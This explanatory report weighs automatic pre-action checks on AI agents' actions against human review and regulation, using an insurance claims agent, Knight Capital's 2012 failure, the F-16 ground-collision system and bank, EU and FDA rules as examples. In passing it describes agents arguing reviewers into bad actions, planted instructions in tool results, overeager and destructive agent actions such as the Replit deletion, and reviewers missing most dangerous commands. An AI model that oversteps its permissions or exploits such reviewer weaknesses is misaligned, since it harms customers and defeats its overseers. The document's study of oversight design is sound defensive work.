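If the insurer sent the 509 alerts to its staff, reviewing them at two minutes each would take 17 hours. At the claims agent's volume of 50,000 actions a day, review would take about 85 hours a day, or the full-time work of ten or eleven people. Staff would also see about 56 false alarms for every real one. In Anthropic's experiment, testers who had already answered 50 prompts refused only about 5% of the dangerous commands. If the staff caught 13.6% of the real alerts, the testers' overall rate, the two steps together would stop about one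 of the ten bad actions, compared with nine if all 509 were refused automatically.

Automatic refusal is acceptable when the agent can find another way to do the task. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's coding agent finds one after more than half of refusals. A claims agent usually has no other way to pay a valid claim, so automatic refusal would make about 500 customers wait.

### Escalation by consequence and reversibility

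Whether an alert justifies a delay depends on the possible loss. At the costs used earlier ($2,000 for a wrong payment, $50 for a needless delay), the insurer should hold any payment with more than a 2.4% chance of being wrong. A flagged action in the example has only a 1.8% chance of being bad, so the insurer should let it through. If the possible loss were $20,000, the threshold would be about 0.25%, and the insurer should hold the payment. With a single alert threshold for every payment, the insurer would hold too many small payments or too few large ones.

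Cursor, which makes a coding tool, applies the same principle by making its reviewer stricter when the stakes are higher. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that the reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once, but they don't give a miss rate.

Reviewing only irreversible actions can reduce the load further. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample of tool calls, only 80 of the 10,000 need review. Suppose five of the ten bad actions are among them. The same reviewer would flag four or five of those five and about four harmless actions, so roughly half of its eight or nine alerts would be correct. A person could also examine all 80 without an automatic filter. The other five bad actions would go ahead, but the organisation could undo them if it noticed in time.

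An agent whose main job is to send money would have a much higher share of irreversible actions than 0.8%, unless the insurer delayed large payments so that staff could still cancel them.

OpenAI's sandbox applies this approach to coding. In an illustrative snapshot of internal use from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. An automatic reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After those refusals, the agent found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. With the reviewer, a person was asked three times instead of 720, but the snapshot doesn't include a count of bad actions among the 713 approved.

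Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, although it found that testers missed most dangerous commands. The recommendation and the finding are compatible if people review a few serious decisions more carefully than a long series of routine ones. The higher rejection rate for plans is only indirect evidence that they do.

### What a reviewer needs to see

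The reviewer of the $4,800 claim might see this message from the agent: "Routine storm claim, documents complete, amount within limit." The message was true when the agent approved the claim, and nothing in it would prompt the reviewer to look further. To judge the claim, the reviewer needs the current estimate of $7,200 with its date, the amount and recipient of the pending payment, the limit that applies, and any changes since the approval. The adjuster's report should be one click away. A program should fetch this information directly from the insurer's records, because an agent that has overlooked the new estimate will also leave it out of its summary.

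Anthropic removes the agent's messages before its model-based reviewer sees a case, so that the agent can't argue for a bad action. It also removes the results of tool calls, where attackers can plant instructions. The reviewer sees only the user's messages and the action the agent is about to take. When Anthropic left in the agent's messages and tool results, the reviewer did worse on overeager actions. When it removed the user's messages as well, the reviewer missed fewer bad actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

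Withholding information makes some actions harder for a reviewer to judge. If an agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, Anthropic's reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's identifier or invented it. Cursor's reviewer can open files, because whether a command that runs a script is safe depends on what the script contains. Gomes and McPeak also ran the same cases repeatedly. If the reviewer sometimes allowed a case and sometimes blocked it, they took this as a sign that the instructions were unclear.

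For human reviewers, the medical evidence suggests making the facts easier to check instead of adding a longer explanation from the agent. An insurer could also have reviewers of large claims enter their own figure before seeing the agent's. That would take longer, but it would remove the kind of suggestion that misled so many of the radiologists.

The insurer can test either change by planting errors, as Anthropic did. It could add a few wrong payments to the queue each week, have the payment program cancel any that reviewers approve, and count how many they catch. If reviewers caught all of the first 30, the upper 95% confidence limit on their miss rate for errors of that kind would still be about 10%. If they were missing most planted errors, the test would show it within a few weeks.

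## The record of automatic checks in trading and aviation

US brokers have had to run automatic checks on their orders since 2011, and since 2014 some F-16 fighters have carried a system that can take control from the pilot. These checks dealt with ordinary programs and human pilots rather than AI agents, but they operated with real money and real aircraft, unlike the experiments on agents.

### What brokers must check before an order

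The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. It covers brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or that let customers do so, whether a person or a program chooses the trade. The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires controls "reasonably designed" to reject these orders before they reach the market:

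- orders that would take a customer, or the whole firm, over a preset credit or capital threshold;
- orders whose price or size is out of range, judged one at a time or over a short period;
- orders that appear to be duplicates.

Because the thresholds apply to totals, a broker can't comply by checking each order alone. The split $9,000 payment would get past a simple gate that checked payments that way. The broker must also keep the financial limits under its own direct and exclusive control, so customers cannot loosen them.

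The rule also requires that surveillance staff receive reports immediately after each trade, that the broker review the controls at least once a year, and that the chief executive certify every year that the controls comply. FINRA, the industry body that supervises US brokers, explains in its *Market Access Rule* that this certification is based on periodic testing of the controls. On paper, then, brokers have a pre-action check, validation of the check, and an audit.

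### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Just over a year after the rule took effect, a program at the firm sent millions of orders that nobody wanted. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure back nine years:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in its order router, the program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to market. It left the code on its servers.
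2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg to stop once a customer's order was complete. Nobody retested Power Peg afterwards.
3. From 27 July 2012 Knight installed new router code in stages, for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The new code reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and no second technician checked the work.
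4. At about 8:01 on 1 August, an internal system began sending staff emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
5. The eighth server then received 212 customer orders carrying the flag, which started Power Peg. With no working counter, it went on sending orders for shares that Knight had already bought or sold.
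6. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Those servers then started running Power Peg too.

In about 45 minutes, the router produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 19,000 for each customer order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. It later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. According to the SEC (2013), the case was the first under the market access rule.

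### Limits on the wrong quantity

Knight had several controls that morning. Each one examined the wrong thing, or examined the right thing without being able to stop an order.

| Control | What it examined | Why the orders continued |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on incoming orders | Customers' orders before the router | The fault was inside the router |
| Price cap | Whether an order's price was within 9.5% of the best quote | It ignored quantity, and it did not cover orders received before the opening auction, such as these 212 |
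| Limits for some trading groups | Positions they already held | They left out orders still waiting in the market |
| $2 million limit on a holding account | The account's total position | Knight had not connected it to the controls on new orders |
| Position monitor | Trades that had already happened | It relied on people watching, sent no alerts, did not display the limits and lagged when volume was high |

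The fourth control came closest, since the unwanted shares were accumulating in that same account. They eventually totaled more than $6.6 billion. At a steady pace, the position would have crossed $2 million within the first second. Senior staff saw the account filling up when the market opened, but it held positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

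Knight had no automatic check that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and no firm-wide capital threshold that would stop new orders. Either check could have used information Knight already had, since another part of its system had registered that the 212 orders were complete. A needless halt would have lost Knight some business, because the router alone carried at least 1% of US share trading, but a few minutes' halt would have cost far less than $460 million.

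People who want checks before actions can reasonably cite Knight. The losses mounted while staff were diagnosing the fault, so monitoring after the trades was too slow. A check on outgoing orders also works without knowing the cause of an error. Ten months earlier, one of Knight's trading desks had mistakenly used test data to generate live prices, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight made fixes for that desk and that kind of mistake, but the SEC faulted it for not asking whether its controls would stop erroneous orders from any system, for any reason.

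The case is much weaker evidence that validation could not have prevented the harm. The SEC found that a written procedure for double-checking the installation could have averted the event, and that a retest in 2005 could have exposed the broken counter. As with the Replit deletion, there were several good chances to prevent the harm through competent validation.

Knight had also reviewed its controls before the rule took effect and concluded that they complied. In March 2012 its chief executive signed a certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply, which was not what the rule required. The reviewers had mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended. They did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned, so they had no reason to notice that nothing checked its output. An insurer validating its payment gate should therefore start from a possible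 harm, for example by having a test copy of the agent try to pay the same claim 1,000 times and seeing what stops it.

Enforcement orders describe in detail how automatic checks in trading have failed, but they don't show how many bad trading orders other brokers' limits have stopped. The trading record therefore doesn't provide a success rate for these checks.

### AI agents and the brokers' rules

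FINRA has begun to apply the same concerns to AI agents. Its 2026 oversight report warned of agents that act without human sign-off, exceed their intended authority or are hard to audit, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda*. *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI* (2025), by the law firm Covington, lists "unsupervised execution of regulated actions" among the risks the report raised.

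FINRA's January 2026 post, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, reminds brokers that FINRA's rules are meant to be technology neutral and that securities law still applies when they use generative AI. It creates no new requirements. If an agent sends orders through a broker's market access, the broker would therefore need the same limits as for any other program. Those limits would catch an agent that bought a thousand times too many shares, but not one that bought a sensible quantity of an unsuitable share for a retired customer.

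### Runtime assurance in aviation

*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), from the standards organisation ASTM, describes runtime assurance, mainly for unmanned aircraft. Runtime assurance puts a trusted check around a component that engineers cannot certify, and the Simplex design is based on it. The 2021 standard is a revision of F3269, which ASTM first issued in 2017.

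The untrusted part is the "complex function", which may be a machine-learning autopilot or a commercial product whose source code nobody outside the supplier can see. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), a marked-up copy that shows the changes between editions, defines four trusted parts around it:

- The **input manager** checks incoming data for consistency and passes on only data that the other parts can rely on.
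- The **safety monitor** judges whether the complex function is misbehaving or taking the aircraft towards an unsafe state.
- The **switch** determines whose commands reach the aircraft.
- The **recovery function** produces commands meant to keep the aircraft safe.

The system covers only dangers that the monitor can recognise and a recovery function can handle. Engineers must show that the four trusted parts meet the assurance level required by a safety assessment, but they can then change the complex function more freely. An insurer would similarly be able to replace the model behind its claims agent without having the payment gate approved again. The 2017 edition added that repeated takeovers on one flight may mean the complex function is malfunctioning. Repeated refusals at a payment gate could likewise justify re-examining the agent.

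ASTM warns that the architecture will not suit every use. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) advises leaving it out if a simple controller would do the job or if engineers can verify the main controller completely. The extra parts cost money, can fail and give attackers more targets. An insurer whose small claims all follow fixed rules may do better with an ordinary program than with an agent and a gate.

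### How an F-16 avoids the ground

ASTM uses ground-collision avoidance as a worked example. According to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024), 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths happen when a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground. The pilot may be concentrating on a target, have lost track of which way is up, or have passed out in a hard turn.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) uses the aircraft's position and performance to repeatedly calculate the path it would follow if it began to recover at that moment, and compares this path with a stored map of the terrain. The pilot keeps control until the path would cut into the terrain plus a safety buffer. The system then takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, five times the force of gravity. It returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

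In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, saw the danger and radioed three orders to recover, but the student could not hear them and the instructor had no other way to intervene. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over at about the time of the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

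### Keeping unwanted activations rare

A system that takes control needlessly can spoil a mission, and pilots may then stop using it. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot thought a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch off Auto GCAS. The developers therefore ranked doing no harm as their first requirement, not interfering as their second, and preventing collisions as their third.

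Designers of automatic ground-collision avoidance systems needed a measurable definition of interference. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they felt they had to. The researchers expressed the timing as "time available", which is zero if a recovery started at that moment would just scrape the ground. From the pilots' choices and ratings, they set a threshold of 1.5 seconds. If the system takes over with less time available than that, an alert pilot would already have acted, so the takeover does not count as a nuisance.

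The developers also listed situations in which the system must not act, including landing and aerial refuelling. It must not act if a subsystem it depends on has failed, because with faulty navigation data it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, choose a setting with smaller buffers for low flying, or turn the system off.

The Air Force tested Auto GCAS before relying on it, in trials that ended in 2010. Air Combat Command reports that the trials covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. By the 3/n rule, that is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.18% for recoveries like those in the trials. Few proposals for checking agents come with a test on that scale, and Auto GCAS has only one manoeuvre to test.

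### Aircraft and pilots saved

*Auto GCAS*, a page from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, probably because it is older. In December 2026 the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division still gave the total as at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), which reported that Israel would install the system on its F-16s. The US Navy is also adopting it for its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week.

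Calling an event a save means judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. That judgement is fairly safe when the pilot is unconscious in a steep dive. Lockheed Martin publishes no matching count of needless activations or of crashes that the system failed to prevent, so the system's benefits are better documented than its drawbacks. The laboratory estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of deaths of this kind, but twelve saves are too few to confirm that figure.

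Even so, this case supports the strong claim, that a check can prevent serious harm which validation would miss, better than Knight does. Air forces select, train and examine their pilots, but no examination can establish that a pilot will stay conscious in a particular turn next year. The information needed to recognise the danger was on board, and the check used it in time to prevent a crash.

### Three office decisions against four conditions

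Auto GCAS works because the hazard is measurable, the limit is clear, the data are fast and reliable, and the fallback is tolerable. The checks that Knight lacked would have met the same conditions, since a program can count shares and a broker can survive a pause in trading. Office decisions vary more in how well they meet these conditions.

| Condition | Insurance payment | Medication order | Credit denial |
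|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable hazard | Yes for an excessive amount, no for a mistaken view of the cause of damage | Yes for an excessive dose or a listed allergy, no for a wrong diagnosis | Mostly no, because a wrong refusal looks like a right one |
| Clear limit | $5,000 without senior review | A maximum dose, with exceptions | A score cutoff, but no agreed line for fairness |
| Fast, reliable data | If adjusters enter new estimates promptly | If weight, allergies and test results are current | If the credit file is correct and belongs to the applicant |
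| Tolerable fallback | Hold the payment, or pay the undisputed part | Call the prescriber, unless the patient can't wait | Ask a person, while the applicant still has no loan |

The insurance payment fits best, as long as the check only has to enforce authority limits and catch duplicates. Such a check could address the $4,800 claim but not the mistaken diagnosis of storm damage.

Medication orders can also suit automatic checks, but the checks depend heavily on accurate data. Suppose a drug has a maximum dose of 15 milligrams per kilogram and a child weighs 20 kilograms, so the limit is 300 milligrams. A check would easily stop a tenfold error of 3,000 milligrams. But if someone had entered the child's weight in pounds, the program would treat it as 44 kilograms and allow up to 660 milligrams, so a double dose would pass. This error resembles faulty navigation data, and a program could catch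 it by checking the weight against the child's age and earlier records.

The right fallback also depends on the situation. A ten-minute call to the doctor is usually acceptable for a routine prescription but could be fatal during a resuscitation. The hospital could write a list of exceptions like the F-16's and have the check warn staff in an emergency instead of holding the order.

Credit denial is the poorest fit. If the bank wrongly refuses someone, it never learns whether that person would have repaid. Holding the refusal doesn't provide a safe state either, because the applicant still goes without the money. A check could still confirm narrower facts, such as whether the score was below the cutoff and whether the stated reason matches the file. Checking whether the bank treats similar applicants alike would still require an audit.

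### Where the analogy fails

An aircraft approaches the ground continuously, so the system can leave the pilot alone until almost the last moment. A single tool call takes a payment from proposed to sent, with no equivalent of the 1.5 seconds of time available. An insurer would have to create that margin by delaying large payments.

The ground also doesn't adapt to Auto GCAS, whereas fraudsters and agents whose actions are refused can adapt to a check, so success at avoiding terrain is little guide to success against people. Office work also has more varied hazards. Auto GCAS prevents one kind of accident but doesn't stop a pilot from attacking the wrong target, just as a payment limit doesn't stop an agent from paying the wrong person $4,000 if that amount is within the limit.

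An agent should not be able to turn off its automatic checks, as a pilot can. Pilots want the checks to work because their own lives are at risk, and having the freedom to disable the checks helped them trust the automation. An agent does not face that risk, and its instructions may come from a fraudster. The rule for brokers is the better model because it prevents whoever sends the orders from controlling the limits.

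The two fields also differ on what should happen when the check fails. Auto GCAS does not intervene, because a healthy pilot can fly without it and a mistaken manoeuvre could be fatal. A payment gate that has lost its connection to the claims file should normally hold the money, because a payment made without the facts may be hard to recover and most claimants can wait an hour. For a hospital's medication check, neither default is safe for every drug, so doctors and pharmacists would have to choose one for each kind of order before the system goes live.

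## What regulators ask for before, during and after an action

US brokers must check each order before it reaches an exchange, whether a person or a program chose the trade. Regulators seldom require such a specific check when an AI agent refunds a customer, refuses a loan or reads a scan. Most of their documents cover testing before release, monitoring during use or records afterwards, and several impose no duties.

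A bank version of the $4,800 claim makes the texts easier to compare. Suppose a bank's agent may refund disputed card payments of up to $5,000, and a separate program checks each refund against that limit. The agent approves a refund of $4,800. Before the money is sent, the merchant sends proof that it has already repaid the customer. A check of the updated file would hold the refund.

### Model risk guidance for US banks

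US bank examiners long judged models against SR 11-7, a 2011 guidance letter. In April 2026, three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. They were the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the FDIC, which insures bank deposits. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

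Validation should generally come before first use, but only for models. The Federal Reserve defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. Rule-based software with no such theory behind it does not count. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI, because they are new and changing quickly. The table applies these definitions to the refund agent.

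| Part of the refund system | Does SR 26-2 cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that runs the agent | No | Generative and agentic AI are out of scope |
| Program that compares each refund with $5,000 | Probably not | It applies a fixed rule |
| Second language model that reviews refunds | No | Generative AI is out of scope |
| Statistical fraud score that the agent consults | Probably | It applies statistical theory to produce an estimate |

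The bank would therefore have guidance on validating the fraud score, but none on the agent that decides to pay or the program that could stop it. Leaving out the program makes some sense, because it is a fixed rule that compares two numbers. Ordinary software tests can show that it works, and comparing past estimates with later outcomes would reveal little about it. But someone still has to ask what a fixed rule doesn't check. Knight Capital's price cap was also a fixed rule, and it did not take into account the number of shares.

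Banks remain responsible for their agents. Under the same footnote, each bank's own risk management determines the controls for anything outside the guidance. A bank does not face supervisory criticism just for departing from the guidance, but regulators can act if managing models poorly leads it to break the law or engage in an "unsafe or unsound" practice.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin accompanying the guidance, stated that the agencies would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". They do not appear to have issued one by early December.

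The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* supports dropping a framework that did not fit language models, but objects that regulators put nothing in its place. It notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had concluded that SR 11-7 was in effect a rule, even though it was called guidance. Banks should therefore expect examiners to ask how they test and monitor their agents, whatever the new text leaves out. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, also argues that banks still have to deal with these risks.

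Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, reports that every routine examination by the OCC or the Federal Reserve now includes some discussion of AI, especially its use in lending, customer verification and sanctions screening. The agencies are mainly gathering facts and have not prescribed specific practices. By October, US regulators were also asking banks whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems, according to Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*.

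### The OCC's framework for its examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54) introduced a framework for the agency's examiners on 4 November 2026. It uses "super intelligence" to cover everything that US law previously called artificial intelligence, along with the technology's future promise, rather than in the usual sense of AI far beyond human ability. The change of name follows an executive order. The OCC considers the framework most relevant to generative and agentic AI, which SR 26-2 leaves out.

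The OCC's framework for examiners reviewing banks' use of super intelligence creates no requirements for banks, and the agency does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), presents most of the framework's content as things a bank "may" or "could" do.

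Before release and after any material change, a bank may write down what an agent is and is not for, who can invoke it, which data and systems it can reach, and which actions it can take. The document may also list the circumstances that call for human review or suspension. It would give the designers of a pre-action check much of what they need, since a program can enforce a list of permitted actions. The range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may depend on how much the use matters to the bank.

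For single actions, the framework distinguishes two kinds of human control. A *human in the loop* reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it, or an action before the agent carries it out. A *human on the loop* monitors the agent and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. A bank may choose between them based on the possible consequences, the agent's autonomy, whether the action is reversible and the number of actions. These criteria are sensible because reviewers do badly with long queues of routine approvals.

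While the agent is running, monitoring and real-time observation may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. Few regulatory texts directly acknowledge that good average performance can hide such events. But observation alone does not stop a transaction, as Knight found with its position monitor.

After an action, the framework relies on what the OCC calls assurance, which includes documentation, auditability and internal audit. Assurance is meant to show that the bank's controls continue to work. That is mainly a judgment about the system, although an examiner would presumably need some individual records to make it.

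A bank could follow all these suggestions and still send the $4,800 refund. It could document the $5,000 limit, treat refunds as moderately risky because it can recover some of them, and put staff on the loop to watch the totals. Whether the agent's approval was still valid when the money went out would depend on a design choice that the bank can make either way.

The framework's central principle is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow, however simple or advanced the technology. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. This fits awkwardly with SR 26-2, which the OCC also issued, because its definition excludes rule-based software however much money the software moves.

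Putting different risks into one category can have serious consequences. Markets and regulators once treated all AAA-rated debt as equally safe, whether it came from a sound company or from repackaged mortgage securities (Systemic Risk Centre, 2025). The category "rule-based software" could hide similar differences, because it includes both a spreadsheet macro and the only program controlling an agent's access to the bank's money.

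### How much force the framework has

The framework applies to a minority of banks. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*), although the OCC supervises many of the largest. In September, the state regulators' umbrella group published its own questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners.

Regulators can still take action over an "unsafe or unsound practice", so the meaning of that phrase matters more than the wording of either guidance text. A rule that took effect on 2 November 2026 gave the phrase its first binding definition, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026). The rule also set a uniform standard for examiners' formal criticisms. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance.

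Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to withdraw policies that make it harder for bank examiners to criticize banks, because the policies could obstruct oversight of AI risks. State attorneys general have also asked Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026).

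This matters for pre-action checks because the danger from a missing check is hard to demonstrate before anything goes wrong. An examiner might notice that the refund program never rechecks the file, but if no stale refund has yet cost the bank much, the examiner may struggle to justify more than a suggestion.

### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, creates binding duties for "high-risk" systems. These include AI that assesses people's creditworthiness or sets prices for life and health insurance, and many medical devices that use AI. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Others fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

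- **Article 9** requires risk management throughout the system's life, and testing before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has set in advance.
- **Article 12** requires the system to log events automatically, including those that help to identify risks.
- **Article 14** requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.
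- **Article 72** requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use.
- **Article 73** requires the provider to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of learning of them and within ten if someone has died.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Articles 9, 12 and 14. The Digital Omnibus amendments postpone it to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Articles 72 and 73 have little practical effect before those dates, because they also concern high-risk systems.

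A probabilistic threshold limits errors only on average. A credit system could meet a requirement to reject no more than 3% of good applicants, and nobody would know which good applicants it had rejected.

Neither the refund agent nor the insurer's claims agent appears to be high-risk, because the Act's list covers credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not refunds or claims for damaged homes. Automatic checks work much better for payments than for credit refusals. Article 14 will therefore require human oversight where fixed rules help least, which is defensible, and leave companies to decide whether to check payments.

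Providers and deployers must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. A dispute can easily last longer. These articles also do not require anyone to keep the model available for an auditor to query. After a serious incident, the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes.

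### Whether Article 14 requires evidence for each action

In *Article 14 at runtime*, Sirkkavaara (2026) reads a much stronger duty into the Act. The piece is a contributor's post on a discussion platform the Commission hosts, and it has no official standing. Sirkkavaara also promotes Vaara, an open-source tool that produces the kind of evidence called for in the post.

Article 14 requires oversight while a system is in use. An agent in use acts through a series of tool calls, so the argument is that, for agents, the obligation has practical effect only when it applies to individual actions. Each consequential action would then need a recorded decision to allow it, refuse it or send it to a person, a risk estimate with a stated margin of uncertainty, and a log entry that nobody could change without leaving a trace.

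Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight commensurate with the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, and describes what the people overseeing the system must be able to do. It does not require them, or a program, to make a decision about every action.

One paragraph of the article does require a check on each case, for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Before the deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately verify it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. Article 12 adds that the logs of these systems must record each period of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and who verified the result. Lawmakers were thus able to require both a check before an individual decision and evidence of it for one especially sensitive use.

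The post also misplaces some of the responsibility by describing Article 14 as a duty on deployers, who would have to justify their arrangements to a notified body (an outside organisation that certifies products). Article 14 mainly governs how the provider designs the system, while a separate article requires deployers to assign trained people to oversee it. The provider of a credit scoring system carries out its own conformity assessment, without a notified body.

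A narrower version of Sirkkavaara's argument is more convincing. A person must be able to reverse a high-risk system's output or stop the system. If an action takes effect within seconds and cannot be undone, the only way to preserve that ability is to hold the action before it takes effect. On this reading, Article 14 could require a pre-action check for some irreversible actions, while an ordinary log and a stop button would be enough for many others. No court has yet decided the point, and the Act's phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" leaves room for disagreement.

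Sirkkavaara's own example shows that recording actions one by one would not be enough. An agent reads data, exports it and then deletes the original. Each call looks harmless alone, but together they can amount to theft. A check has to take the earlier calls into account to detect this, as in the simulated evacuation flights.

Remy Wehrung, replying to the post, asks why anyone gave the agent all three permissions. Removing one would prevent the theft without any judgment at the moment of action, much as separating Replit's databases would have protected Lemkin's data. Sirkkavaara answers that without a record of what the agent did, outsiders have only the deployer's word that the permissions were justified. Both points are sound, because preventing the harm is separate from showing an outsider that the prevention worked.

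There is a mathematical limit to how well anyone can meet the demand for a margin of uncertainty on each risk estimate. Sirkkavaara points out that a risk of 0.4 calls for more caution if the plausible range is 0.15 to 0.85 than if it is 0.35 to 0.45. The post suggests conformal prediction as one way to calculate the range. But a conformal range is normally correct only on average, so a regulator should not read it as the probability of error for one particular action.

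### Medical devices that change after approval

Medical regulators face a related problem when a company wants to change software they have already reviewed. On Littlewood and Strigini's strict view, every change makes earlier test results worthless as evidence of reliability. But requiring a new submission for each retraining would be slow and would discourage improvements.

In 2022 Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a way round this, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan together with the device. Under guidance that the FDA completed in December 2024, a plan for AI software has three parts:

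1. A description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and releasing each change, with criteria that it must meet.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they affect one another.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol. The authorisation doesn't cover changes that fail the criteria or that the plan doesn't describe.

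Suppose some software flags possible strokes on brain scans. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner, provided the new version detects at least 90% of the strokes in a test set of 500. The old version found 450 and the new one finds 460, so the manufacturer releases it. The new version might find 30 strokes that the old one missed, and miss 20 that the old one found. It is better overall and meets the plan's requirement, but a patient whose scan resembles one of those 20 is worse off.

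The plan provides for checking the change but not that patient's scan, so the patient's protection has to come from elsewhere, usually from a doctor who also reads the image. The software could help by flagging scans on which its old and new versions disagree. This pre-action check would use information the manufacturer already has, but it would miss any stroke that both versions overlook.

Approval of a change control plan can also become outdated, because the FDA accepts the test protocol based on what the manufacturer knows at the time. If hospitals later use the device on much older patients, the 500 test scans may no longer represent the device's patients, and a new version could pass the test while performing worse in practice. Regulators and manufacturers can reduce this risk by specifying when the test set must be renewed.

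The idea could still be useful for office agents, whose suppliers often replace the underlying model. A bank could decide in advance which updates need full validation and which its staff may accept after rerunning a fixed set of cases. It would then not have to validate every update from scratch or accept them all on trust.

### When each duty applies

The table sorts the main duties and suggestions by the point at which they apply.

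| Text | Before release | Before one action | During use | After the action | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 | Validation, but not of agents | Nothing | Monitoring of performance | Internal audit | No |
| OCC framework | Written limits, risk classification, testing | Human approval where the stakes justify it | Monitoring and real-time observation | Documentation and audit | No |
| Rule 15c3-5 | Controls must be in place | Automatic limits on every order | Immediate trade reports to surveillance staff | Yearly review and certification | Yes |
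| AI Act, most high-risk uses | Risk management and testing | No general duty to check each action | Human oversight, logs, performance data | Incident reports | Yes, once in force |
| AI Act, remote biometric identification | As above | Two people verify each match | As above | As above | Yes, once in force |
| FDA change control plan | Review of the device and planned changes | Nothing | Tests of each planned update | Not part of the plan | Yes, for manufacturers that use one |

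Only the broker rule and the biometric paragraph, which protect against quite different harms, require a check on each case before anyone acts on it. For the broker rule, a program can compare thousands of orders a second with a limit. Under the biometric paragraph, two people can verify each match that leads to action because there are comparatively few of them. If two people each spent two minutes on every one of the claims agent's 50,000 daily actions, the work would take more than 3,300 hours a day. A general duty to check agents' actions would therefore have to rely mostly on programs or apply to only a small share of actions.

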